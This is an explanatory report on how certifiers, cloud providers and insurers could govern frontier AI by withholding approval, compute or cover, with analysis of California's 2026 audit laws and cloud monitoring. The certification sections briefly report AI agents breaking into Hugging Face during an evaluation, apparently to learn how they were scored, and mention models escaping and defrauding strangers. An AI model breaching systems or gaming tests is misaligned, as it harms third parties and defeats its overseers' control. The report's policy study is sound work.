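# Private gatekeepers over AI compute: how certifiers, cloud providers and insurers could govern frontier AI

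## What a private gatekeeper is, and why compute can be withheld

Private gatekeeping over AI compute is a proposed way of governing the most capable AI systems, in which private firms would refuse to provide services a developer needs if the developer falls short of a safety standard. Suppose a company wants to rent ten thousand specialised chips for four months to build a new model. The cloud provider that owns the chips asks for a certificate from an outside body that has checked the company's safety practices, and for proof of insurance against harm the model might do to others. The certifier may refuse the certificate because it finds the company's testing inadequate. If the certifier is satisfied, the company may still find no insurer willing to write the policy. Even if the company has both documents, the cloud provider may turn it away because it cannot establish who is paying. Any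 of the three firms can stop the project without a government official making a decision.

The case above combines separate ideas. No law joins the three gates (a gate being the point at which a firm decides whether to supply or refuse), and no published proposal seems to work out all three together in detail. But parts of the arrangement already exist. Recent laws in some US states provide for private assessors of AI developers, called independent verification organizations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that cloud providers have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Insurers decide which losses involving AI their policies will cover.

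### Frontier AI, certificates and insurance cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few firms that build them. Such a system starts out as a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, computers pass vast amounts of data through the function and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Once the model is deployed, each answer to a user takes a much smaller calculation, called inference. But popular models answer so many requests that inference already made up most AI computation by early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A firm that controls the computers can therefore refuse to provide the computation to train a model, or withdraw it at any time while the model is in public use.

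Compute means the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and deploy AI models. It is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and his successor has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. A chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips working together would take just under four months. Few companies want to pay for that much hardware up front, which is one reason developers so often rent it.

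Certification is a check by an outside body against a written standard. The body reads documents, tests the product or inspects the organisation, and then issues or refuses a certificate. It may later withdraw a certificate it has issued. The certificate helps people decide whether to trust a product they cannot examine themselves.

Under liability insurance, a developer pays a premium and the insurer promises to cover, up to a limit, the damages the developer owes to people it harms. The insurer first studies the risk, and can then charge more, require precautions, write an exclusion (a clause that removes one kind of loss from the policy) or refuse to insure the developer. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, whereas a certifier that does so usually risks only its reputation, unless the law makes it liable.

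### Kraakman's four conditions

The theory of gatekeepers comes from the law of corporate fraud. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Kraakman called this "gatekeeper liability" when they could prevent it by withholding their cooperation. His standard examples were accountants and lawyers. A company that wants to sell shares on false figures needs an accountant's signature, so the accountant can stop the sale by refusing to sign, without proving fraud in court.

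Kraakman did not think that the law should press every such bystander into service. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose will deter it.
2. Private incentives to refuse are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
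4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Penalties deter people who expect to pay them. They do little against someone the authorities cannot find, or against a judgment-proof firm, meaning one that might cause more damage than it could pay for. This argument applies to only some of the harms AI can do. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that penalties after the event probably suit many of them, especially those that come from misuse. It reserves control in advance for harms too large for anyone to compensate, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. On that view, a frontier training run may need a gatekeeper, but an ordinary customer-service chatbot does not.

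The three gatekeepers differ on the condition about private incentives. A cloud provider earns money from every customer it accepts and, unless the law requires otherwise, bears little of the harm that a customer's model does to third parties, so it loses revenue and gains almost nothing by refusing a customer. A certifier paid by the developer is in much the same position. An insurer has its own reason to be selective because it pays claims, but only for losses that its policy covers and up to the policy's limit.

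Reliability is the most demanding of the four, because it contains two requirements. The gatekeeper must be able to stop the conduct, which it cannot do if the customer can switch to another supplier or manage without one. It must also be willing to stop it, and the record of gatekeepers in finance is discouraging on this point. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, writes that among the well-known flaws of relying on gatekeepers are that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and that they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. He adds that several gatekeepers usually act on a large transaction and affect one another's behaviour. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, another of his articles, treats their power to deter fraud as interdependent, so three gatekeepers need not be three times as safe as one.

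Kraakman counted among the costs of gatekeeping both what the gatekeeper spends on checking and the burden on innocent third parties, since a firm that must be suspicious of everyone becomes harder for everyone to deal with. Legal rules can also backfire, as an example from Zittrain's history shows. In 1991 a US court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its system, because it was something like a bookseller, a passive conduit with no reason to know of the defamation. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which carries heavier responsibility, because Prodigy had undertaken to screen its message boards for objectionable material. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. Congress overrode the decision the following year, but any rule that makes firms liable because they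 screen still gives them good reason to avoid screening. A cloud provider deciding how much to find out about its customers' work would face the same choice.

Kraakman also distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower alerts the authorities when it detects something wrong. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client and can watch and influence more complicated conduct. A cloud provider that only checks whether a developer holds a certificate is a bouncer and needs little expertise. An insurer that renews a policy each year, with inspections and conditions attached, is closer to a chaperone. Chaperoning costs more and makes the gatekeeper more dependent on the client's continued business.

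### Regulator, intermediary and target

Kraakman started from the liability of bystanders, while political scientists who study regulation identified a similar role by asking how rule-makers get things done. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017) add at least one intermediary to the usual model of a regulator that makes rules and a target that is supposed to obey them. An intermediary may interpret the rules, help the target follow them, monitor its behaviour or vouch for it to others. For frontier AI, the target is the developer, and certifiers, cloud providers and insurers are possible intermediaries.

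A regulator brings in an intermediary because the intermediary has something the regulator lacks, such as staff in the right places, technical expertise, independence, or better standing with the people concerned. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has too few inspectors to monitor all food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors who do some of the monitoring. Independence is the easiest of these assets to lose, since an intermediary may be formally separate from the company it checks but still depend on that company's fees. In 2012, a deadly fire struck a Karachi factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified.

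The regulator in this model does not have to be a government. AAPSS (2017), the American academy that published the article, describes the model as extending beyond regulatory agencies and even beyond the state. For AI, three quite different kinds of gatekeeper could therefore act as regulators: certifiers, cloud providers and insurers.

One kind of private gatekeeper acts for the state. The law specifies what it must check and when it must refuse, so its own opinion of the customer hardly matters. In their study of cloud providers, Heim and colleagues give the examples of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in response to specified violations, and banks, which must keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows of money. A cloud provider with a statutory duty to turn away uncertified developers would be a gatekeeper of this kind.

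A licensed gatekeeper has more discretion. The state decides which private bodies may do the checking and can revoke their approval, but it leaves the judgment in each case to them. The independent verification organizations in US state laws are licensed gatekeepers.

A contractual gatekeeper has no public appointment. An insurer can decline a risk, and a cloud provider can close an account for breach of its terms of service, without a statute authorizing them to do so.

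One firm can hold two of these positions at once, and it matters which one it is acting in. A statutory duty binds every provider in a country, so no provider loses a customer to a domestic rival by obeying. A contractual gatekeeper can relax its standard whenever a large customer threatens to leave, which is the weakness that Kraakman's reliability condition identifies. A developer refused under a public rule can usually argue that the gatekeeper misapplied the rule, while one refused for purely commercial reasons may have little to rely on beyond the contract and competition law.

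### Why compute is the easiest input to refuse

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, while the original holder keeps its own. Chips are physical machinery, so two companies cannot both have full use of the same chip at once, and somebody has to house and power it. Sastry and colleagues use this contrast to identify four properties that make compute governable.

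Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of advanced chips, usually in one large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because the owner of a physical machine can keep a particular user off it. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds, and operations, memory and communication bandwidth can be reported and independently verified. The supply is also concentrated. A handful of companies, and at some steps only one, design the leading chips, build the machines used to make them, and manufacture the chips themselves.

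Concentration has to be judged separately for the cloud, because a monopoly in chip-making equipment does not determine how many firms rent out compute. In early 2024 the rental market was also concentrated, though less severely. Sastry and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated it outside China, and that most major developers of large models were subsidiaries or partners of those companies. There would therefore be few gatekeepers to supervise, but they have a stake in many of the developers they would be policing. Some developers also own their data centres and rent from nobody. Heim and colleagues argue that rules for compute providers should cover internal supply, so that a company cannot escape them by failing to name itself as a customer. This is legally sound, but a company that acts as its own cloud provider is not a third party, so the word "gatekeeper" fits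 it badly.

Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to cover a hazardous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, a given level of ability takes less compute each year, which makes its development harder to notice or refuse. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield reply that the most capable models will still come from a small number of very large users as long as extra compute keeps buying extra ability. If they are right, controls on compute can still reach developers at the frontier, but not those reproducing what the frontier could do a few years earlier. Control over compute also weakens once training is over, because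 a trained model is a file. If someone steals or publishes it, the cloud provider that served the original developer cannot stop copies running on other people's machines.

Each gatekeeper would withhold what it supplies. The cloud provider would withhold processing time, by declining an order or cutting off an existing customer. The certifier would withhold approval, and the insurer its promise to pay for harm to others. Of the three, training physically consumes only processing time. A developer without a certificate or a policy can still train its model unless a law, an investor or a supplier requires one. Heim and colleagues suggest, for example, that a cloud provider could verify that a frontier system has an adequate licence or certification and refuse to deploy it otherwise. They present their scheme as a complement to regulation of developers, so the provider's refusal would enforce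 a public authority's rules.

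## Certifiers: who sets the standard, who checks, and what a certificate buys

A court, supplier or insurer that relies on a certificate needs some idea of how the certifier reached its verdict. That process depends on earlier decisions about who may certify, what standard they apply, what evidence they use and who pays for the certification.

### From approval to withdrawal

Usually a public body decides who may act as a certifier. California's governor signed two laws that do this, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), anyone who sells certain AI audits in the state must join a public register from 2029. Auditors must describe their services and the procedures and standards they follow, and pay an annual fee that may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. Registration does not prove that an auditor is competent, but it does bind the auditor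 to rules of independence. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) adds a higher grade. An auditor may apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organization (IVO), and must then show that it is competent and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. Auditors presumably pass the registration fees on to their clients.

Somebody has to turn a law into requirements that a certifier can test. AI statutes tend to tell developers to manage risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, call this gap a technical deficit. Governments expect industry standards bodies to fill it, but Hadfield and Clark think this is a false hope. Their example is ISO/IEC 42001,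 an international standard for managing AI systems. A company that follows it must adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, assess how its AI affects people and keep records. But the company chooses the objectives and works out the technical detail itself, so two developers could both comply while tolerating very different risks.

Hadfield and Clark also see a democratic deficit in how standards are set. When steam boilers were exploding on American riverboats, the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for them in 1836, and everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. It is harder to decide whether a hiring system discriminates, because there are several conflicting statistical measures of bias, and courts and regulators have long treated discrimination as a question of law. Hadfield and Clark object to leaving such choices to technical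 committees whose members mostly work for the companies that will apply the standard. They also object that the public has to pay to read the standards. They paid about $2,500 for fourteen ISO standards on AI.

Frontier AI risks fall somewhere between those of the boiler and those of the hiring system. People agree that a model should not help a terrorist make a pathogen, but they may still disagree about how much added danger to accept from a model that is also very useful to biologists. Engineers have no special authority to settle that disagreement, and California's laws do not resolve it. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. SB 813 tells the agency to consider existing standards and to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

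Once a certifier has a standard, it gathers evidence. It can send a model questions as any customer would and score the answers, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that this gives an incomplete picture. An outside evaluator might test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but it would not know how often real users ask such questions or which filters shaped the answers, and it would struggle to tell whether the developer later changed the model. Better evidence requires internal records, access to the model before release and time from the developer's staff. The developer therefore bears a good part of the cost of an audit on top of the fee, and it controls what the certifier sees.

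AB 1405 deals with poor access by requiring auditors to disclose it. The auditor's report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the available evidence or access. It must also describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix it. This is more informative than a pass mark, but less convenient for a gatekeeper that wants a yes or no, because someone still has to judge which deficiencies are serious. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, but not to send it to the state or publish it, so a cloud provider or insurer that wanted to read it would have to ask the developer.

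Certificates also go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, but it proposes an audit once a year. A certifier that discovers a serious change between audits needs the power to withdraw its approval, and the state needs a similar power over the certifier. In California, the agency must give an auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct or contest the problem before removing the auditor from the register. This protects auditors from arbitrary treatment, but an incompetent auditor may keep working for some time after the agency has noticed the problem.

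### Compulsory, optional and public certification

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out an early version of the idea behind the IVO laws. Governments license several private regulators, which compete to sell regulatory services, and require companies to buy from one of them. In Hadfield's more detailed 2026 account, the government first chooses an outcome. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model makes a terrorist group no more likely to be able to build one than existing non-AI tools do. Each private regulator then works out technical requirements and tests intended to achieve that outcome. A developer must sign up with one of these regulators and pay for its services, or face penalties. While it remains in good standing with its regulator, it is also in good standing with the government. The government checks whether each regulator's methods produce the required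 outcome, and can suspend or cancel its licence if they don't.

This has a partial precedent in American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation of securities dealers, writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve the rules. FINRA has no competitor, though, and Hadfield regards competition as essential. Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models reliably, and finding out will take a lot of research. A market would give private regulators a reason to do that research, and those run for profit could raise money from investors to fund it. A government agency can rarely match that budget or hire as freely.

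Her scheme works best where the government can measure the outcome. If self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers, officials can compare accident rates without understanding the software. They cannot do this for engineered pandemics, because the goal is to have none, and several years without one could be due to good regulation or luck. Officials would instead have to judge whether a regulator's laboratory tests were a sound substitute for the outcome. That requires much of the expertise the government lacks, which was the reason for using private regulators.

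Ball proposes to make certification optional but reward it. He was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private AI governance, when he published the proposal. A government commission would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. If a customer misused a certified developer's model and hurt someone else, the developer would have a safe harbour from tort liability, which is civil liability for injury and damage. The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during internal testing and defrauds strangers.

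He compares AI with the telephone network. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, because no company could provide a technology with so many uses if it were liable for all of them. Without some protection from liability, he argues, judges and juries with no particular knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits reached them. He is willing to adjust how much protection developers get. Legislators might limit full protection to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, a developer would get only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection at all.

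A safe harbour is worth at most the damages a developer expects to pay without one. A large company facing many moderate claims would value it highly. But the worst catastrophes would cause more damage than the company could pay for, and protection from damages beyond its assets is worth nothing to it. Developers therefore have reason to seek optional certification mainly to limit their liability for ordinary harms, and any improvement in how they handle the worst risks comes from what the certifier puts in its standard.

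Certification by a public regulator avoids both the market and the reward. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft. Any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold would go through it, in these stages:

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies agreed safety and security measures and then authorises training.
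2. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for deployment. The regulator specifies each one and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets it.
3. After training come the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues conditions for its deployment, together with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

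Under this scheme, a developer needs permission twice, and it can be refused the first time before it has spent its money on compute. A refusal has direct legal force, so it doesn't depend on a court, cloud provider or insurer to take effect. The scheme's weaknesses are mostly technical. *Certified Safe* lists among them the difficulty of writing a complete set of requirements, designing experiments that really show each one is met, and stopping a developer from using an unapproved model internally. Aviation regulators can draw on mature engineering standards. Hadfield and Clark note, for example, that the Federal Aviation Administration accepts a privately written standard, DO-178C, as one way to show that aircraft software meets its requirements. A public certifier of AI would have no standard as well established to accept.

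| Design | Must developers take part? | Who writes the detailed requirements? | What does approval give the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Yes | Competing licensed regulators, to achieve outcomes set by government | Good standing with the government |
| Ball's scheme | No | Competing licensed certifiers | Protection from liability for customers' misuse |
| *Certified Safe* | Yes, above a compute threshold | A public regulator | Permission to train, then to deploy |
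| California's 2026 laws | No | Auditors, using industry standards and criteria identified by a state agency | Evidence that a court may weigh |

### How California's liability shield disappeared

The first AI version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's design, but the bill ended far from it. SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records, and its text was entirely replaced a month later, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Under the new text, the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. A certifier could decertify a model that stopped meeting its requirements. The California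 Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis names Fathom as the bill's source.

The original bill would have let a developer whose AI system injured someone plead, as an affirmative defence, that the system was certified at the time. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even when the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a valid certificate could have ended the case. An amended version soon replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that a Senate committee then held the bill in May 2025. The version that returned in January 2026 dropped the presumption and gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission. By the end of August the legislature had dropped the commission too and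 given the work to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed this much milder bill by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against it.

The audit's scope also narrowed. One earlier definition covered whether an AI system met state law's minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. In the final text, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that compliance with state law requires. An auditor might therefore check whether a large developer follows the safety framework that another California law requires it to publish. The auditor could find that the developer does so without deciding whether the model is safe to release.

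The signed law does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it offers very little to those that do. It does not amount to a state endorsement of any model. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could present the audit as a sign of care, and the injured person could reply that it was shallow. A court might well have considered both arguments without the statute.

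Commissioning an audit may even carry some legal risk. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe deficiencies and to keep the documents for at least ten years. If a developer ignores a warning and the feared accident happens, a plaintiff who obtains the report has good evidence that the company knew of the danger. A developer that never commissioned an audit has no such report. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, but a plaintiff could still use the report to prove ordinary negligence. Since the law neither requires developers to commission audits nor rewards them much for doing so, its effect will depend largely on whether customers, insurers or cloud providers start asking for audits.

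SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the agency has until January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs. Each IVO must then report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. These reports do not have to include what the IVO found at any particular developer.

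### Connecticut, Virginia and the claim to be first

The same press release from the bill's author describes SB 813 as a "first-in-the-nation" framework for independent assessment of AI risks. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reported a similar claim by Fathom before the signing. Connecticut has a stronger claim to being first. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, writes that Connecticut's AI law, enacted that spring, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company in court but not fully shield it. California was therefore first only if a temporary pilot does not count. The journalist Richard Ramos reported a narrower claim from the governor's office, that the two California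 laws are the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. This is easier to defend because AB 1405 contains detailed rules for auditors, although the criteria for IVOs remain unwritten.

Connecticut's pilot might produce useful evidence before California designates anyone. The pilot allows up to five certifiers, so officials could compare their standards and see whether developers prefer the strictest or the most lenient. Virginia is further behind. According to Weil, it has directed a state commission to study the IVO model.

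A bill in Congress would go further than any of these states has. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 with support from both parties, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. This would fix two weaknesses of the California laws, because developers could not avoid the audit and the findings would reach someone other than the developer. Developers would still be the paying customers of the IVOs that audit them.

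### The developer as customer

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, regards that role as the basic flaw in the IVO model. Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its certifier. The certifier wants to be rehired, and the developer can switch to a rival it expects to be more lenient. Competition, which Hadfield and Ball value because it rewards better methods, then rewards leniency. Weil cites the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. Companies issuing securities shopped for the agency that would rate them highest, which put competing agencies under pressure to give high ratings.

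Because few companies build frontier models, each frontier certifier would have very few clients and would depend more heavily on keeping each one.

Proponents of the model cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American firm whose safety mark appears on billions of products, because people trust it even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil gives two reasons why the example does not support their case. First, the laboratory began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned, and it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Second, although manufacturers now pay, the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might electrocute, so they want the mark to be reliable. A frontier model may instead cause a cyberattack on a company that never bought it, which leaves the developer's customers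 unharmed and with little reason to demand a stricter certifier.

This argument is persuasive for attacks on outsiders, but it does not cover everything that frontier models do. A bank that gives a model access to its accounts bears much of the loss if the model makes a mistake, so it has good reason to ask who audited the developer and how thoroughly. Such customers could keep certifiers honest about reliability and data security, but they would do much less to keep certifiers honest about biological weapons.

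Weil argues that a safe harbour would make matters worse. Full liability gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no certifier has thought of, while a shield gives it a reason to do only what earns the shield. He directed this argument at SB 813, which was still moving through the Assembly in July 2026, when he described it as having failed that session. The bill had not contained the shield since January. His argument still applies to Ball's proposal and to any state that revives the earlier draft.

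California's law is less open to this abuse because an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit, so developers have little reason to shop around for a lenient auditor. The pressure on certifiers to be lenient would grow if audits became more valuable, whether through a liability shield, a legal mandate, or a rule that cloud providers sell frontier compute only to certified developers. The last of these would make a certificate more valuable than almost any liability protection, because a developer that rents its chips could not train without one.

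Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the firm assessing the risk also pays for its mistakes. Other proposals would keep the certifier and try to correct its incentives.

### Licences, revocation and random assignment

State approval is the simplest safeguard. An agency can refuse certifiers that are owned by developers or that lack qualified staff. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. It also forbids an IVO to accept payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but leaves a more common problem, which is that a certifier paid the same fee whatever it finds may still expect to win next year's contract only if its report is favourable.

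Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, but points out that a regulator loses its whole market if the government revokes its licence. She argues that this threat is credible because other licensed regulators can take over its clients. The threat is a weaker deterrent, however, when each client provides a larger share of the regulator's income. Suppose a certifier has five clients of equal size, and any of them would leave if refused. Refusing one costs the certifier a fifth of its income. Passing it costs nothing unless the government finds out and revokes the licence, in which case the certifier loses all its income. On money alone, leniency pays if the chance of revocation is below one in five. With a hundred equal clients, the figure would be one in a hundred. Fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation would all give the certifier more reason to refuse,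 but a market with so few developers needs an unusually vigilant government.

Ball's proposal also gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers before anything goes wrong. If the government revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses the safe harbour. If one client of a notoriously lenient certifier caused a major accident and the certifier lost its licence, another client would lose its protection too, even though its own models had harmed nobody. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct only.

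Revocation may be too blunt to use easily. If one certifier covered most of the industry, revocation would expose all its clients to lawsuits on the same day, so officials might hesitate. Developers could then be safer sharing a lax certifier with many others than being the only client of a strict one. Limiting each certifier's market share would help, but there are so few developers that the limit would have to be one or two clients each, and a certifier with one client would depend entirely on that client.

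Both safeguards assume that the government can recognise a lax certifier. Weil thinks this defeats the purpose of the model. Policing certifiers takes a public body expert enough to question their technical judgments and independent enough to resist powerful firms, and a government with such a body would need private certifiers much less. Hadfield concedes that the integrity of her scheme depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators, but she expects this to be easier than regulating developers directly. There would be fewer private regulators than developers, the government could demand data from them as a condition of their licence, and each would have an interest in exposing a rival that misrepresented risks. She adds that politicians and public regulators can be captured too, through campaign donations and the prospect of jobs in industry.

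How much expertise the government needs depends on how it supervises. Reviewing every audit would be almost as demanding as doing the audits. Repeating a few, chosen at random, would take far fewer people and still show whether a certifier's reports could be trusted. A small agency could reasonably do this, provided the tests themselves were sound. But if all the certifiers used the same inadequate test, a repeated audit would agree with the original, and neither Weil's objection nor Hadfield's reply fully resolves that problem.

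Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest more directly. An agency would keep a list of approved certifiers and pick one at random for each developer. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay every certifier at a fixed rate. A certifier could then fail a developer without losing income, and a developer would gain nothing by looking for a more lenient certifier. Each developer's payment could depend on its size or compute use, but not on the verdict.

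Having an agency assign certifiers would remove the competition that Hadfield and Ball want. Both let developers choose their certifier, and Hadfield expects competition for clients to produce cheaper and less burdensome methods. A certifier guaranteed its share of the work would have less reason to improve. The agency could give more work to certifiers with better methods, but then it would have to judge the methods. Someone would also have to manage the fund, and if developers jointly controlled its budget, they could underfund strict certifiers even if they couldn't choose which one certified them.

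Random assignment also combines poorly with voluntary certification. In California, a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could go without an audit. Random assignment therefore needs either a legal duty to be audited, as in the FRONTIER Act, or a benefit from certification that developers can't do without. Access to rented compute would be such a benefit if enough providers required certificates.

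### Competence, and the safety of the tests

Even a fully independent certifier can test for the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* describes a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937, mainly for children with sore throats. The company's laboratory had approved it after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. When patients began to die, an American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity tests and found that the medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than a hundred people died. An outside inspector with no financial ties to the company would also have approved the medicine using the company's tests.

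Testing frontier models can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Weil points to the weakened safeguards and failed containment that the incident revealed. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, but a certifier that wanted to know how dangerous a model could be would have to run similar tests. It would need the skills to isolate the model from real networks, watch what it did and judge whether the score measured the intended ability, and strict rules on conflicts of interest would not supply those skills.

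AB 1405 requires an audit team to have, collectively, the specialised knowledge the audit needs. SB 813 requires the agency to consider lapses in cybersecurity when it draws up procedures for suspending an IVO. Ball's ideal commission would judge licence applications solely on the applicant's technical ability to do the work.

But most people with the relevant experience got it at the developers, and may hold shares in them or hope to return. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning someone to audit a company if that person had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company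 for twelve months after the audit. The final law forbids them only to seek or accept such a job during the audit, so someone who audits a developer can go to work for it the day after finishing. The longer ban would have removed that temptation, but also made auditing a less attractive career for the people best able to do it.

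## Cloud providers: what they can see and what they can switch off

A certifier mostly sees what the developer shows it. A cloud provider runs the developer's work on its own machines, so it can observe some things itself and can stop the work directly. But it observes hardware, so its value as a gatekeeper depends on how much the hardware's behaviour reveals about the developer's project.

### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

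Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

A cloud provider's first security task is to protect whatever the customer stores or runs on its machines, including model weights, code and data. The provider guards the building, keeps each customer's work separate from other customers' and blocks intruders from the network. If it does this well, nobody steals the weights and takes the model beyond the provider's control. Heim and colleagues thought that existing measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

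Record keeping requires the provider to organise and protect information it already has, such as names, payment details, invoices and hardware performance logs, and to keep it for a set period. Investigators can then trace a model that has caused an accident back to the company that trained it, and governments can follow trends in compute use from anonymised totals. The provider doesn't have to judge anybody to do this, and Heim and colleagues rate it as highly feasible.

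Cloud providers can check customers' claims against identity documents and hardware logs. A customer might, for example, say who it is and that it plans to train several small models instead of one large one. If the claims and records don't match, the provider can ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank asks about an odd payment, and refer serious discrepancies to a regulator. Spot checks may be enough for low-risk work, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring.

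Enforcement starts with a finding that a customer has broken a rule, either from the provider's own checks or from an outside body, such as a regulator that has denied a licence. The provider can then refuse an order, slow the work down, reduce the number of chips, stop one job or close the whole account. A provider can easily close an account but would find it much harder to stop one particular model, because it may not know which model is running if it does not read its customers' code and data. A rule against deploying unlicensed models would therefore be difficult to enforce precisely, even for a willing provider.

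### Telling training from inference

A provider can often work out what kind of job a customer is running without opening any files. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results so that they all continue from the same updated weights, and they repeat this for weeks. The provider sees a very large group of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. During inference, small groups of chips can each hold a copy of the model and answer users separately, so there is usually more internet traffic, and it rises and falls with demand.

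Providers have some of the evidence before the job starts. A customer that orders tens of thousands of AI chips with very fast connections between them probably wants to train something large. The invoice then shows how many chips the customer used and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify those figures. Power consumption and network traffic add detail. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that providers often collected such data already to improve their services.

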